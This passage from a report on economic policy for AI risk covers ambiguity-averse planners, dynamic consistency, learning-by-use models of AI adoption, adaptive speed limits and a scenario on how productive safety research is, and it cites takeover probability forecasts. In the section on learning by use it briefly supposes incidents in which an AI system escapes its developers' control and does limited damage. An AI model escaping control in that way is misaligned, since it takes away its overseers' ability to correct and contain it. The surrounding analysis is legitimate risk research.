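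*When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) shows that a person who represents uncertainty with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information. One reason is dilation, in which new evidence leaves the person more uncertain. In the paper's example, a probability that was 10 percent for everyone before a test becomes anything from 0 to 20 percent after it, whatever the result.

According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), free information can have negative value for a maxmin planner who has to act on it, but never for one who can commit to a policy that ignores it. A government would find that commitment hard to keep, because few ministers could say in public that a system had failed its safety test and that they had decided in advance to ignore the result.

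### Repairs and what they cost

One repair is to change the set of priors. Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that maxmin planners are dynamically consistent if and only if they update each prior by Bayes' rule and their set of priors is "rectangular". This means that if the set includes one expert's view after a pass and another expert's view after a fail, it must also contain a prior that combines them.

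In the safety-test example, this adds a prior on which the risk is 20 percent whether the system passes or fails the test, and so also 20 percent before it. The worst-case value of fast development is now 96 from the beginning, so the planner chooses slow development at once, never abandons a plan, and has no reason to avoid the test. But both experts had put the risk before the test at 10 percent. Because of a forecast that neither holds, the planner gives up 8 points of utility that both thought were available. The new prior also breaks the condition, described in an earlier section, under which society's set contains only weighted averages of its members' priors.

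Making the set rectangular does not change the result for the original panel. The hazard could then switch from one expert's figure to another's from year to year, but the worst sequence is still 3 percent every year, so the run is still zero.

The smooth rule can also be repaired, by applying it one period at a time. The planner works backwards from the end, calculates what each later year is worth, and applies ambiguity aversion only to the coming year's risk. Heal and Millner report that the version Klibanoff and colleagues developed in 2009 puts no restriction like rectangularity on the set of priors.

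The drawback is that ambiguity aversion loses most of its effect. A planner who decides once a year with η at 10 treats the first year's hazard as 0.93 percent, compared with 0.84 percent under the linear pool. The run lasts six years, compared with seven under the linear pool on the same yearly schedule and 2.5 in the original plan. With monthly decisions, the difference from the linear pool almost vanishes. The effect of η therefore depends on how often the planner decides, which has nothing to do with attitudes to disagreement.

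It is harder for a planner to make the yearly decisions agree with the smooth rule as applied to the whole run on the first day. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) finds that this requires a condition much like rectangularity. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) cites a further result, by Chandrasekher and colleagues, that such a planner must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. The planner would then have to replace the worked example's power function with the exponential form of φ, which makes the planner's caution depend on the size of the population.

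Which repair to choose depends on what the planner can commit to. If a law could fix the run at 2.5 years and nobody could repeal it, the smooth rule would need no repair.

### When each new system is a new urn

Each of the four experts believes the hazard is constant, so every safe year is evidence about the risk in the next. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) question this kind of assumption with an urn of five balls. A coin toss decides whether one ball is black or white. The other four include at least one black ball and at least one white ball, and nothing else is revealed about them.

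If the urn stays the same, a person who keeps drawing a ball and putting it back will eventually learn the mixture, and the ambiguity goes away. Now suppose a new administrator, who knows nothing about earlier urns, replaces the four balls that don't depend on the coin before every draw. The person can still hope to learn the colour of the remaining ball, but even if it is black, the next urn could contain two, three or four black balls. A bet on the next ball therefore remains ambiguous even after many draws. Epstein and Schneider represent this with a set of possible links between the evidence and the truth, alongside the set of priors. The planner's set of beliefs usually shrinks with experience, but it can widen after a surprise.

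Whether safe years with today's AI are good evidence about tomorrow's depends on which urn is the better picture. A calibrated scenario by Gan shows how misleading a safe record could be. It follows the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, on the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outdoes top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, the hazard rises from about 0.5 percent a month to a rate that would mean a 70 percent risk in one month, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The total probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. By this report's calculation, someone who believed all of this would put the probability that the first 15 months are safe at about 71 percent, so they would have little reason to be reassured by those months.

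### Learning by waiting

Economists have built several models of how fast to adopt AI while society learns about its dangers. Most start from a single prior, so they apply to a planner who has already pooled the experts' estimates.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, the damage grows with the technology's power, and some sectors that have switched can't switch back. With μ as the probability that a disaster is coming and λ as its yearly arrival rate if it is, the belief falls during safe times at the rate

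λμ(1 − μ)

This is equivalent to the learning rule a planner would get from a linear pool of two experts, with weight μ on one who is certain that the hazard is λ and weight 1 − μ on one who is certain that it is zero.

A sector should switch once its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology. This happens earliest in sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption starts slowly and usually speeds up once society is fairly sure no disaster will come.

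In their numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20 percent. They doubled a survey median of about 10 percent for existential risk to cover other harms too. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors can't go back to the old technology. By this report's calculation, the probability that a disaster is coming falls to 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

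In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly. Faster growth makes the technology more powerful by the time a disaster strikes, so the damage is greater. It also makes the distant future a larger part of what society stands to gain, and a short delay gives up little of that future. In Jones's simple model, by contrast, faster growth favours starting, and even the pessimist would start at 20 percent a year. His planner can't wait and learn, and his catastrophe destroys everything however advanced the AI is. Acemoglu and Lensman's result also reverses when the damage is small relative to the technology's output.

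They assume that the planner is risk-neutral and that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. The second assumption matters more for the panel, because the four experts disagree about the danger of running AI, and their planner would learn nothing about that from years without it.

### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops that assumption. His planner has two periods and learns about harm only if people use AI in the first. The more they use it, the more likely the planner is to discover any harm. He uses the term "lab learning" for the case where evidence arrives without any use.

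Suppose, to put invented numbers on his model, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period at full adoption, does damage of 5 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts 0.9 as much as the first. Without any learning, the planner should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 20 percent. If use reveals harm and adoption is reversible, the limit rises to 32 percent, because one bad period buys the chance of a good one. (A formula in the January 2024 draft would give 46 percent, but it has a minus sign where the draft's own derivation leads to a plus.)

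When adoption is irreversible, learning from use moves planners towards partial adoption. Without learning, a planner who put the probability of harm at 18 percent would adopt fully, and one who put it at 22 percent wouldn't adopt at all. With learning, they adopt 58 and 44 percent in the first period, by this report's calculation. The first planner holds back in case bad news comes, and the second adopts some to find out more about the harm.

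| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Society learns from use | Learning speeds up first-period adoption | Learning slows an optimist and can speed up a pessimist |
| Society learns in the lab | No effect | Learning slows an optimist and has no effect on a pessimist |

Gans has in mind harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which people can observe and then respond to. Nobody would be left to respond to extinction, so his argument for speed applies to that risk only if using AI produces warnings that are serious enough to change minds but mild enough to survive. Incidents in which an AI system escapes its developers' control and does limited damage might count, but the panel's model doesn't include any such incidents.

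Testing before release is a middle course. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, compare ways of regulating AI when people are uncertain, and disagree, about how likely it is to be misaligned with society's interests. Gans describes their "beta testing" as a way to learn without actually adopting the technology, which would suit a planner who fears even brief adoption.

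### A speed limit that moves

The speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo study combines learning by use with learning by waiting. In their model, the firm can't scale a technology back down, and it may know more than the regulator. The firm is also keener to go ahead than society would want, because it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success.

The regulator first works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. It then caps the technology at that path but lets the firm go more slowly. The cap is an "adaptive" speed limit because it moves as the regulator learns.

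They prove that no other scheme of caps or taxes gives a better worst-case guarantee. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the best the regulator could do is control the technology directly, and the cap achieves the same result. If the firm knows more, it will sometimes stay below the cap, either because it has learned of a danger or because it wants more evidence before taking an irreversible step. Since the firm is more eager than the regulator to go ahead, its reasons for holding back are good reasons for society too.

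They also show that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this speed limit is the only one of the schemes with the guarantee that the regulator will never want to abandon. Under some alternatives, for example, a firm might stop short of the cap to avoid a charge, and the regulator would then want to waive the charge.

As the first section noted, this rule's worst case covers only what the firm might learn and want. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and everyone shares one prior about which, so the rule does not take the worst case over priors as the maxmin planner does. A regulator with the four experts on the panel would have to pool their probabilities, or pick one expert's, before the theorem could be used to set the cap. The cap would be strict with the pessimist's probabilities and loose with the sceptic's. The proof supports capping speed and adjusting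 the cap, but it does not settle whose probabilities to use.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for safety work that could make a harmful technology safe while society waits. An adaptive speed limit is still the best scheme in that case, but it follows a different path.

### When nobody knows how well safety research works

Gan's model replaces the set of experts in the smooth and maxmin rules with a set of possible values for the productivity of safety research, meaning how much protection a month of research provides. A regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no milestone in AI development will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't catch up. A rule guarantees both promises only if it keeps them at every productivity the regulator can't rule out.

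The hazard ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without protection, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. At the productivity that fits the AI Futures Project's judgements, each halving takes 2.9 months even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months. The schedule allows 30 months, counting the 18 months of full-speed development and the extra year. If productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value, no rule can keep both promises.

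Gan then finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of its fitted value. The company spends the first year only on safety research, then develops AI at the original pace. Computing power quadruples in a year in this scenario, so capability research now needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can still go to safety. At 0.69 of the fitted productivity, this leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for full-speed development at the fitted productivity. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, and they get no services in the first two years because no computing power is left to serve them.

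These figures come from one group's judgements, and Gan points out that others put the risk much lower. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, gave 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk doesn't change the two productivity limits, as long as the ceiling falls in proportion. Gan reports both risk and lost services but doesn't weigh one against the other. The planner in the worked example would weigh them. Given a single choice between a gamble and no AI, that planner would refuse a 75 percent risk for any amount of growth, but would accept an 8 percent risk if survivors' consumption rose to more than about 2.1 times today's level. The earlier limit of about 5.4 percent applies to a planner who can choose when to stop.

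As with maxmin, the guarantee depends on the least favourable possibility that the regulator takes seriously. If one credible adviser says that safety research might be half as productive as the fitted value, both promises become impossible to guarantee. Unlike with maxmin, evidence can change this. Experiments on today's systems could show how much protection safety research gives, without anyone having to run the dangerous systems first. If they ruled out every productivity below the fitted value, the policy of this type that gives up the least service would need only 7.5 months of safety research at the start. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services instead of 13 percent, with the risk still at 8 percent.
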